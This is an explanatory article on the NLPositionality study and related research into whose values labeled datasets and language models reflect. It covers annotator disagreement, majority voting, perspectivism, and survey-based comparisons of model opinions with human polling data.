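# Sebastin Santy's NLPositionality and the study of whose values language models reflect

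## Why it matters who labels the data

Many systems that process language learn from examples that people have labeled. To build a hate speech detector, a team collects online posts, asks people called annotators to mark each one as hate speech or not, and trains a model to reproduce the marks. Annotators often disagree, and what they consider offensive may depend on where they grew up and what they believe. In *NLPositionality* (2023), Sebastin Santy, Jenny Liang and colleagues introduced a way to measure whose answers datasets and models reflect. They asked volunteers in 87 countries to relabel items from two datasets, then compared each demographic group's answers with the original labels and with the output of five models. The closest matches were mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award from the Association for Computational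 Linguistics, the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP).

Santy came to the question through his work at Microsoft Research on NLP for low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on and which technology serves badly. He then began a doctorate at the University of Washington with Katharina Reinecke, a co-author of NLPositionality. He and Liang, of Carnegie Mellon University, are the paper's first two authors and are credited with equal contribution. Sewoong Oh, a machine learning professor at Washington, lists Santy as a current member of his group. Santy still studies where human data comes from. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), including Oh, argued that relying on pay alone can lower the quality of the data people produce.

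### From many votes to one label

Datasets usually store one label per item. Several annotators judge each item, and the team keeps the answer most gave, a rule known as majority voting. This works well when each item has a right answer and annotators make occasional, independent mistakes, because those mistakes tend to cancel out.

Majority voting works less well on an item like this invented one. A comment under a football video reads "Time for the hill people to go home." Seven annotators decide whether it is hate speech. Four come from the plains, take it as banter aimed at the visiting fans, and vote no. Three come from the hills, have heard the same words used to demand that they leave town, and vote yes. The dataset stores "not hate speech." That entry looks the same as one for a comment on which all seven voted no, and it doesn't show that the annotators split exactly by group. If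 the pool had included four hill people and three plains people, the stored label would have been "hate speech."

Annotator pools are rarely so evenly balanced. Suppose one annotator in five comes from the hills, and seven randomly chosen annotators label each item. Hill people form a majority on about 3 items in 100. The plains reading wins on the other 97, even though a fifth of the annotators would reject it every time. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that majority voting pushes minority perspectives out of the data.

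Researchers usually summarize disagreement with inter-annotator agreement, a measure of how much more often annotators give the same answers than chance would produce. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if labels were random, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A single figure for the whole pool cannot distinguish a confusing item from a split between groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore divide the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio near 1 means that the group's members agree with outsiders about as much as with each other, while the hill annotators would score far above 1.

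Nobody can run this check on most existing datasets. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, of which only 12 came with detailed information about the annotators. For *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (2022), Biester, Sharma and colleagues asked the creators of 23 datasets for such information. Sixteen replied, and most of them had never collected it or thought of doing so.

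### Does background change the label?

The evidence that it matters who labels the data is strongest for hate speech. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. (Maarten Sap later co-wrote NLPositionality.) Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords, with no overlap between the categories. The participants also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including the belief that hate speech does harm and the endorsement of racist beliefs.

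Attitudes predicted the ratings better than demographics did. The study reports Pearson's r, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relation. For the anti-Black posts, people with stronger racist beliefs gave lower offensiveness ratings (r = -0.51), as did people with more conservative politics (r = -0.37), while people who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful gave higher ones (r = 0.45). Women rated the posts as more offensive than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Black participants gave an average rating of 3.85 out of 5 and White participants 3.59, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how *racist* they rated the posts. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that one factor accounts for, which is about 26 percent for racist beliefs. On the same scale, gender accounts for 2 or 3 percent.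 Race accounts for about 1 percent, partly because only 13 percent of the sample was Black.

Because their first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, Sap and colleagues ran a second that was more like ordinary dataset building. They used 571 posts and 173 annotators, and each post went to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators. The associations with racist beliefs and with belief in harm were in the same direction as in the first study, though some only approached significance. Across the two studies, more conservative annotators also tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. Finally, Sap and colleagues compared the human ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs.

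Pei and Jurgens built POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. In the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comment 0.29 points higher on average than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated it 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men and women did not differ significantly. Black annotators also tended to rate the same email as more polite than other groups did.

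Groups differed even in reading comprehension, where one would expect a right answer. People with graduate degrees matched the official answers somewhat better than people who had finished only high school, and the gaps by race and age were larger, which Pei and Jurgens relate to known inequalities in American education. But in a hand check of 50 items on which the crowd had not perfectly matched the official answers, the crowd was right and the official answer wrong on 8.

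Two features of the offensiveness analysis call for some caution. First, the statistical model accounts for differences between comments but not between annotators. It therefore treats 50 ratings from one habitually severe person as 50 independent pieces of evidence, which makes the group differences look more certain than they are. Second, Pei and Jurgens correlated each racial group's average ratings with the comments' scores in an earlier dataset. They found r = 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and inferred that the earlier annotators were probably White. Group size could produce part of this gap. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the US, five or six of those would come from White annotators and roughly one from a Black annotator. An average of five or six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, and less noisy scores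 tend to correlate more strongly with other measures. The same problem affects any study that ranks groups of unequal size by r, including NLPositionality.

Biester and colleagues did guard against the first problem. They tested whether men and women differed in how they labeled four datasets, on emotion in headlines, word similarity, sentiment and inference between sentences. They shuffled the gender tags among the annotators up to 10,000 times and counted how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. The only difference they found was that men chose intermediate labels, such as "somewhat positive," more often in the sentiment data. They also tested whether women agreed more with other women than with men, and whether men agreed more with other men than with women, but found nothing significant on any dataset.

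This negative result is weak evidence for the headline dataset, which had only six annotators, three men and three women. There are just ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so the test could hardly have detected anything. The other datasets had hundreds of annotators each, so the result means more for them. Biester and colleagues chose the four datasets mainly because the data were available, and they note that sentiment and emotion have a less obvious link to identity than hate speech has. The earlier results that Prabhakaran and colleagues collect are also mixed. One study of sentiment found systematic disagreement between racial groups but not between genders. Another, on the safety of chatbot conversations, found little difference by race or gender alone, but did find differences between combinations of the two. Demographic effects seem to be specific to particular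 tasks and kinds of item rather than general.

### Groups and individuals

Even a real difference between group averages may be a poor guide to any one member. Inferring the individual from the average is called the ecological fallacy, and Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether it matters in data labeling. They added layers specific to demographic groups to models that predict each annotator's labels for toxic content, but the layers did not significantly improve the predictions.

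In a later, larger study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) pooled five datasets with 147,648 annotations by 2,614 people, including the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, to predict how a given person would label a given text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

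When the test texts were new but the annotators were familiar, demographics improved predictions a little and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. When the annotators were new as well, neither demographics nor IDs improved on the text alone. This was expected for IDs, since a new number carries no information, but a real pattern linking group to label should have carried over to new members of the group. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier gain from demographics mostly to annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so that a description like "Hispanic, 40 to 44, woman, college degree" identified one person, just as an ID number would.

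This is compatible with what Pei and Jurgens found in some of the same data. Their offensiveness annotators disagreed a great deal (alpha was only 0.29), and group averages about a third of a point apart can account for only a small part of that disagreement. The question remains open, because Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Eve Fleisig and colleagues reached a conflicting result in 2023 on how useful demographics are compared with annotator identity. The 2025 test also left out politics and attitudes, which were the better predictors in the study by Sap and colleagues. Still, the test undermines the assumption that a particular member of a group will rate higher because the group does on average.

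### What to do with disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between annotators can be information to keep, rather than noise to remove by majority vote. Santy and colleagues adopt it from Valerio Basile and colleagues (2021). Its first practical demand, a modest one, is to publish every annotator's label along with the aggregate, and the next is to build models that can use those labels. They cite Barbara Plank (2022) on models that handle disagreement, for instance by predicting a distribution of labels. For the football comment, such a model would ideally return 43 percent "hate speech" instead of a flat no. The percentage still wouldn't show who the 43 percent are. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues (2022) used a shared network that models each annotator separately, which preserves the pattern of disagreement until it makes a prediction.

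Perspectivists object to how teams prepare annotators, as well as to the final vote. Teams commonly treat high agreement as proof of quality, and run pilot rounds and training sessions until agreement rises. Pei and Jurgens point out that this presupposes that every item has a true label and that dissent is error. Fleisig and colleagues (2024), among others, question the assumption of a single ground truth. If that assumption is wrong, the training sessions may remove legitimate differences before the votes are counted.

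Still, some datasets ought to enforce one view. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguished datasets meant to record many views from datasets meant to apply a single one. This distinction determines how to interpret a dissenting label. If a platform has a written rule that telling a regional group to "go home" is hate speech whatever the intention, then the four plains annotators misapplied the rule and their majority is wrong. If the team asked only whether the comment seemed hateful to them, nobody made a mistake. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions and gave no definition, noting that earlier work had found large disagreement even when annotators received one. The problem arises when a team collects opinions and then treats the majority's opinion as a rule.

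### Positionality and design bias

People who build a dataset choose its language, the source of its texts, the question to ask and who annotates it. Santy and colleagues trace such decisions to positionality, the perspective a person holds because of identity, background and experience. The term comes from social research, where scholars state their own position so that readers can take it into account. Scott Allen Cambo and Darren Gergle (2022) extended it to models, defining a model's positionality as its social and cultural position relative to the people it affects. NLPositionality extends the term to datasets. Santy and colleagues also state their own position in the paper. They all lived in the United States, and as computer scientists with a quantitative bent, they approached positionality as something one can determine and measure.

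NLPositionality focuses on design bias, which occurs when a system works better for some populations than for others because of choices its makers made. In the paper's running example, Carl in the United States and Aditya in India both want to use Perspective API, and it works better for Carl. A researcher born in the US will probably begin with American English statements, and the finished tool may then miss "presstitute," an insult aimed at journalists in India. This can happen without anyone intending it or even noticing it.

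Santy and colleagues separate design bias from social bias, using an older distinction by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. A social bias exists in society before the system does, and the system absorbs it. Their example is a language model that completes "man is to doctor" with "woman is to nurse." A design bias arises from the system itself, as when captioning software fails to transcribe women's speech. The two may overlap if the captioning fails because its makers had few recordings of women, since that shortage may have social causes. The distinction still changes what researchers look for. They check a system's output for stereotypes to find social bias, and compare how well the system works for different people to find design bias.

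Santy and colleagues need a way to group people, and they use demographics. They concede that beliefs vary within any group and that a person's attitudes might be a more reliable guide to her positionality, as the annotation studies also suggest. They present the demographic comparison as an initial exploration.

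## How NLPositionality measures alignment and what it found

NLPositionality requires only volunteers, a set of items, and the dataset's labels or the model's outputs for those items. Because it needs no access to a model's training data or inner workings, it also works on closed commercial products.

Santy and colleagues applied NLPositionality to judging how acceptable everyday actions are and to recognizing hate speech. By May 25, 2023, they had collected 16,299 annotations from 1,096 people. Of these people, 612 had rated actions, producing 11,294 annotations, and 484 had rated posts, producing 5,005.

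### Choosing contested items

The actions, such as "telling a woman what to do," came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of social norms that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues, including Sap, published in 2020. The team kept only actions labeled "controversial," meaning that about half the public would be expected to agree. They drew 300 of these, spread equally over moral themes such as fairness, loyalty and authority.

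For hate speech, NLPositionality used 300 posts from Dynahate, a dataset that Bertie Vidgen and colleagues released in 2021. Dynahate's annotators wrote the posts themselves, in rounds. The 300 posts came from rounds 3 and 4, when the annotators were writing implicit hate, which is harder to detect than open abuse. Half of the posts were labeled hateful, and these were split equally among the types of target.

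Contested items reveal differences between groups, but they also limit what the results describe. Every group would probably agree with Social Chemistry's label for kicking a dog, and a sample with many such actions would give higher correlations for every group.

### Why volunteers

Many NLP teams hire annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks whose workers come mostly from the United States and India. Santy and colleagues instead used LabintheWild, a website where unpaid volunteers take part in online experiments to learn how they compare with other people. The experiments take 5 to 15 minutes and require no registration. Reinecke and Gajos, in *LabintheWild* (2015), counted nearly 750,000 completed sessions in the site's first two years, with participants from more than 200 countries. One experiment, which involved clicking on dots for about five minutes,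 drew 556,330 participants with the slogan "Can we guess your age?"

The NLPositionality experiments also used slogans, such as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?", and collected about 38 annotations a day for more than a year at no cost per label. But *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) points out that experimenters have little control over how fast volunteers arrive. That study supplemented its volunteers with paid workers.

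Volunteers may also give better data. *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* (2024), which recruited both volunteers and paid participants, states that LabintheWild experiments have repeatedly produced higher-quality data than paid platforms, but the evidence that Santy and colleagues cite is more mixed. In *Pay Attention, Please*, August and Reinecke (2019) gave the same 30 reasoning puzzles to 272 LabintheWild volunteers and 97 paid workers on Mechanical Turk. The paid workers scored 1.86 points lower, after adjustment for age, education and other traits. But 36 percent of them passed a hidden attention check, compared with 23 percent of the volunteers, and they dropped out less often. The volunteers apparently tried harder at the puzzles, while the paid workers read the instructions more carefully. Labeling hate speech requires reading a definition and applying it, so these results only partly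 support the choice of volunteers.

Reinecke and Gajos ran an experiment closer to the task, in which people rated the look of 30 websites twice, after seeing each for half a second. Most volunteers weren't clicking at random, since 92 percent of the 10,735 North American participants gave two sets of ratings that correlated above 0.60. All 20 participants in the original laboratory study had also exceeded that level.

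In the 2025 position paper *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy and colleagues made a general argument for preferring volunteers. They start from a 1973 study by Mark Lepper and colleagues of preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Children who drew for a promised reward later spent less of their free time drawing than children who got no reward or a surprise one. Their drawings were also slightly worse. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behavior, so someone who draws for a prize concludes that the prize is their reason for drawing. Santy and colleagues think people who are paid to produce data lose interest in a similar way. Platforms then raise pay and tighten control, and workers respond by looking for shortcuts, which now include handing the task to a language model. The paper names LabintheWild among the few projects that have kept unpaid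 contributors engaged for years, and suggests games as another way to collect data from people who want to take part.

The argument is most convincing when people already enjoy the task, as the children enjoyed drawing. It is less obvious that many people would label thousands of hateful posts for pleasure, though NLPositionality asked each volunteer for only 15 labels. The position paper also acknowledges that money motivates people almost everywhere, while the appeal of curiosity or competition varies between individuals and cultures, so unpaid projects may over-represent some groups.

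That is awkward for a study that compares cultures. About 73 percent of LabintheWild's early participants were in college or had a degree, and their mean age was 29. In NLPositionality, roughly three quarters of the annotations came from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries. (The share is approximate because the published counts by country add up to slightly more than the stated totals.)

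### What the volunteers did

Participants first gave consent and filled in a form. They had to name the country where they had lived longest and say whether they had taken the test before. Other questions, such as those about age, education, religion and native language, were optional. Only people in the United States saw the question about ethnicity, so "White" and "Black" in the results refer to participants there. The form did not ask about politics, though politics had mattered in the study by Sap and colleagues.

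Each participant then rated 25 actions or 15 posts. They rated actions on a five-point scale from "It's very bad" to "It's very good," and posts as "Hate speech," "Not sure" or "Not hate speech." The instructions defined hate speech as abuse aimed at a social group and gave examples. Swearing at a bad camera, for instance, did not count.

After every answer, participants saw how an AI system and other people from their country had answered. This made the test more fun, but it could have affected later answers. A volunteer who keeps marking posts as hateful, and keeps learning that the AI and others from her country did not, may become more lenient. The feedback could therefore make people from one country look more alike, and closer to the AI, than they were at the start. Santy and colleagues do not list this possibility among their limitations. Comparing participants' first few answers with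 their last few would give an idea of how much the feedback mattered.

### From ratings to a correlation

NLPositionality then averaged each group's ratings of each item. On a scale from -2 ("very bad") to 2 ("very good"), women gave "telling a woman what to do" an average of -1.33, which the paper reports as "It's bad." Men averaged -0.38 and non-binary people -0.33, and the paper reports both as "It's okay." But the variance for the non-binary group was 4.33, and only one set of ratings on this scale fits both that variance and the average: one "very bad," one "bad" and one "very good," so none of the three people in the group said it was okay.

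The team grouped countries by the cultural clusters in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. They chose these over continents because Asia, for example, includes countries as different as Japan and Saudi Arabia. The clusters are also broad, and the one for West and South Asia includes India, Israel and Vietnam.

The team then computed Pearson's r between each group's averages and the dataset's labels, or a model's output, across the items. If x is the dataset's score for an item, y is the group's average, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all items, then

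r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

An invented example with five actions and three groups shows what this measures.

| | Dataset | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | -2 | -1.5 | -1 | -2 |
| Action 2 | -1 | -1 | 0 | -1.5 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Action 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| Action 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| r with dataset | | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

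Group A's scores nearly match the dataset's, while Group B ranks the actions in a rather different order. Group C correlates perfectly with the dataset even though it is much harsher and rates nothing above "okay." Its scores rise by half a point whenever the dataset's rise by one, and the correlation, r, is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on an upward-sloping straight line. Group B's and Group C's scores both differ from the dataset's by an average of one point.

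So differences in overall severity don't affect r. That matters for hate speech, because people often disagree about how bad a comment must be to count as hate speech. If the gap that Pei and Jurgens found between Black and White annotators were the same for every comment, it would not change r.

Finally, Santy and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which makes the test for statistical significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. They had 49 groups, so they divided their threshold of 0.001 by 49 to get about 0.00002. Passing the test shows that a group's r is unlikely to be zero. It doesn't show that one group's r is higher than another's, and the paper ranks groups by the raw values.

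### What they found

The team compared the volunteers' ratings of actions with Social Chemistry, GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) and Delphi, a model of moral judgment whose authors include Liang and Le Bras. For hate speech, they used Dynahate, GPT-4 and three detectors: Perspective API, Rewire API and HateRoBERTa. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are historical. The table gives r for the four groups in the paper's headline finding and for two it describes as marginalized.

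| | English-speaking countries | College-educated | White | Aged 20–30 | Non-native English speakers | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social acceptability** | | | | | | |
| Social Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Delphi | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| **Hate speech** | | | | | | |
| Dynahate | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
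| Perspective API | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Rewire API | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| HateRoBERTa | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

*"English-speaking countries" means that the person had lived longest in one.*

The difference between country clusters is clearest in Dynahate, where people from English-speaking countries have an alignment score of 0.70 and the next cluster has only 0.47. Their lead almost disappears in Social Chemistry, where they score 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the Confucian cluster (China, Japan, South Korea and their neighbors) and 0.73 for the Baltic countries. With Delphi, the Baltic cluster scores higher than the English-speaking one, 0.72 to 0.61.

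"English-speaking" would therefore describe the result more accurately than "Western". The cluster that includes Germany, the Netherlands and Scandinavia supplied more annotations than the Confucian cluster but has a lower r in six of the table's eight rows. "Educated" also needs a qualification, since people with PhDs have a lower r than people who finished only high school in every row except Delphi's.

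The results for the two marginalized groups are more consistent. In all eight rows, non-binary people have a lower r than both men and women, and non-native speakers have a lower r than native speakers, though the language gap for Perspective API is only 0.01. Comprehension may account for part of the language gap, because the posts were in English and a reader who misses a slang term or an allusion will rate a post differently whatever her values. Non-native speakers also agreed less with each other about hate speech (alpha was 0.27, against 0.40 for native speakers), and noisier averages tend to lower r.

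Other results don't fit the main finding. White participants have the lowest r of any ethnic group with Perspective API, which Santy and colleagues call unexpected. They also report that GPT-4 is closer to Asian Americans than to White people on hate speech, but the figures are 0.39 and 0.38. An r of this size has a standard error of about 0.05 even with all 300 posts, so the two are effectively tied. White participants' last place with Perspective API is hardly more reliable, because Native American and Black participants are only 0.02 and 0.03 above them. Some of the highest values come from very small groups. The r of 0.77 between Dynahate and residents of West and South Asia is based on 21 annotations.

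The paper also states that people who attended professional school consistently have the lowest alignment of any education group. This is true for most of the models, but for Dynahate they rank second highest of the six groups, at 0.61.

GPT-4's low correlations on hate speech may come from the wording of its prompt rather than from its values. GPT-4 was asked whether a post contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language," while the volunteers were told not to count mere rudeness. A model that answered its question perfectly would still have disagreed with them. This mismatch lowers GPT-4's correlations in general and is little evidence of which group it favors.

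Santy and colleagues also conclude that datasets tend to align with the people who labeled them. Most of Dynahate's annotators were White, young, British, female and native speakers of English. The dataset fits the pattern on all these traits except gender, where men have a slightly higher r than women (0.65 and 0.63). Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly in their thirties, but volunteers in their twenties match it better than those in their thirties (0.74 and 0.66). Annotators' backgrounds are a plausible cause of the pattern, but two datasets are too few to separate their effect from that of other choices, such as where the texts came from.

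### Stated limits and recommendations

Santy and colleagues acknowledge that demographics are only a proxy for positionality, and that their volunteers selected themselves and needed internet access. Some groups had too few participants to represent the whole group, and treating them as representative risks tokenism. The researchers also analyze one trait at a time, reporting correlations for women and for Black participants but not for Black women, which is a real gap given the earlier findings on chatbot safety. The method works best for classification. To judge longer generated text, annotators would need training that unpaid volunteers are unlikely to complete.

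Santy and his colleagues advise researchers to record every design choice and to state their own positionality and assumptions in the paper. They recommend involving communities harmed by design biases, for instance through panels of people with direct experience, and building datasets with large international teams. They also want researchers to recruit annotators from varied backgrounds, record who those annotators were and, in line with perspectivism, release individual labels. They warn against averaging the labels of diverse annotators. Their own method averages within groups, and they accept that this can hide individual variation, as it did with the three non-binary raters.

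Santy and colleagues do not ask for every language technology to work for everyone. Some of the most useful ones are built for a particular population. They cite Masakhane-NER, a dataset for recognizing names in African languages, and AfroLM, a language model for 23 of them. A low r with American college students would not be a flaw in a hate speech detector made for Nigeria. It would be a flaw if a company offered the same detector in both countries but only one of them had shaped it. Santy and colleagues add that measuring a system's positionality does not mean endorsing the system, and that researchers should keep asking whether some systems ought to exist.

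## Comparing models with opinion polls and cultural surveys

NLPositionality infers a model's perspective from its judgments of particular actions and posts. Other researchers give a model survey questions and compare its answers with people's. Polling organizations have already collected the human answers, often from thousands of people chosen to represent a country, so the researchers only need to question the model.

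### OpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions. The Pew Research Center had asked its panel of US adults these questions in 15 polls on topics such as guns, privacy and health. Because Pew also records who its respondents are, the team could separate the answers of 60 groups, including Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 or over.

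The team showed each model a question with lettered answers. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the team could read off the probabilities of "A," "B," "C" and so on instead of asking the question many times. They set aside the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. If a model gave A a probability of 0.3, B 0.1 and the other letters zero, its answer distribution was 75 percent A and 25 percent B. Unlike NLPositionality, this method needs access to the model's probabilities.

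Santurkar and colleagues compared a model's distribution of answers with a group's using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving an answer two steps along the scale counts twice as much as moving it one step. They divided the distance by its maximum, the number of options minus 1, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical distributions score 1. They averaged these scores over all questions and called the result alignment.

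Here is an invented question about how much gun violence worries people.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |

Matching Model A's answers to the group's means moving 30 percent of them one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps. That averages 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1 step per answer, out of a possible 3, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Model C is twice as far from the group as Model A. It would be only one and a half times as far if the measure ignored the order of the options and counted how many answers have to move, which is 90 percent for Model C and 60 percent for Model A. However, Model B, which has no preference, scores higher than Model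 A, which always gives the group's most common answer.

### Whose opinions the early models matched

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now outdated. All 60 demographic groups in the study were closer in opinion to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

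Some of the nine were base models, trained only to continue text from the internet. The others were trained further on human feedback. The base models were closest to moderates and people with lower incomes, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. OpenAI's base model ada had an alignment of 0.81 with very conservative people and 0.79 with very liberal ones. For text-davinci-003, a later model trained on feedback, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71. AI21's feedback-trained model, however, stayed close to the base models.

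The groups whose opinions OpenAI's models matched best resemble the workers who, according to an earlier OpenAI paper, had given the company feedback. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the feedback caused the match, because OpenAI has not published who gave feedback on its commercial models. All nine models poorly reflected the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

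The table above helps explain why feedback training lowered alignment with the public overall. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on one answer, as Model A does, and it approved of Joe Biden with near certainty. Its low score therefore partly reflects a loss of variety. The model fails to represent a divided public, but the score doesn't show that its most probable answers were unusual. The shift from conservatives toward liberals is harder to explain this way, since the researchers compared the same answers with each group. That shift also had exceptions, such as religion, where text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives.

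The team also tried demographic prompting, telling a model to answer as a member of a stated group. They did this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways and, for each question, counted only the description that worked best, which makes the method look more effective. Even so, most models improved only modestly and still matched some groups better than others.

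Part of the difficulty is that members of a group disagree. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, used the same polls to predict individuals' answers. With no information about the person, text-davinci-003 chose the right answer 43 percent of the time. Demographics and political leaning raised this to 47 percent, and adding eight of the person's most relevant past opinions raised it to 54 percent. Those eight opinions alone gave 52 percent. Orlikowski and colleagues later found, similarly, that annotators' earlier labels were more informative than their demographics.

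### From one country to many

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method beyond the United States. The researchers, a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey to one Anthropic model. They measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions without regard to the order of the answers.

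The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Many of these populations are WEIRD, meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The model's answers can still differ greatly from theirs. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

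Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people in the matching countries. Asking the model how someone from a given country would respond did bring them closer, but it sometimes produced stereotyped answers. For example, about 31 percent of both Russians and Americans call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 74 percent when asked how a Russian would respond.

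Tao, Viberg and colleagues released *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* in 2023 and later extended the study to models from 2024. It used only ten questions, on matters such as trust, abortion and respect for authority. Social scientists already use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues told five OpenAI models to answer as an average human being, then measured each model's straight-line distance from 107 countries and territories on the map.

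All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. By default, GPT-4o, the newest, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When the prompt said that the respondent was born and lived in a particular country, GPT-4o's average distance from the named country fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43. So a model can give typically Finnish answers by default and still represent Finns' beliefs inaccurately when the prompt names Finland. Across the three GPT-4 models, naming the country reduced the distance for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

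### How much depends on the question

These studies assume a model gives roughly the same answers however it is asked. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this assumption with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that used it on language models had instructed the models to pick an answer. Without that instruction, four of the ten models Röttger and colleagues tried never picked one. Models that declined usually said that an AI has no opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides.

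Small changes in the prompt's wording, such as asking for the model's "view" or "thoughts" instead of its "opinion," also changed its answers. Across ten versions of the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. When the team then asked for free text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and made the opposite change on none. Because the shift went in only one direction across unrelated topics, it looks more like an effect of the format than a set of political opinions.

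Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 of the questions Durmus and colleagues had collected, reversed the order of the answers, and switched between asking for an answer's number and asking for its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also reexamined a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The model ranked countries when it had to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time.

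Another of their results is less damaging than it looks. With demographic prompting for 15 countries, the models' answers were, on average, 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from one another. An optimized prompt cut this to 1.94. But each country's figure is an average over many people, and averages tend to sit near the middle of the scale, and so near each other. A model that picks one definite answer will be far from all of them, even if most people in the country it was prompted for would give the same answer.

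Survey researchers can reduce the noise. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for all but the oldest model. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they repeated their analysis with other prompts and with the answers reordered. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports steadier estimates from fewer samples when a model reasons before it answers. The general direction of a model's answers is more stable than its exact position. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested for wording stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass on similar grounds, citing work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different political tests.

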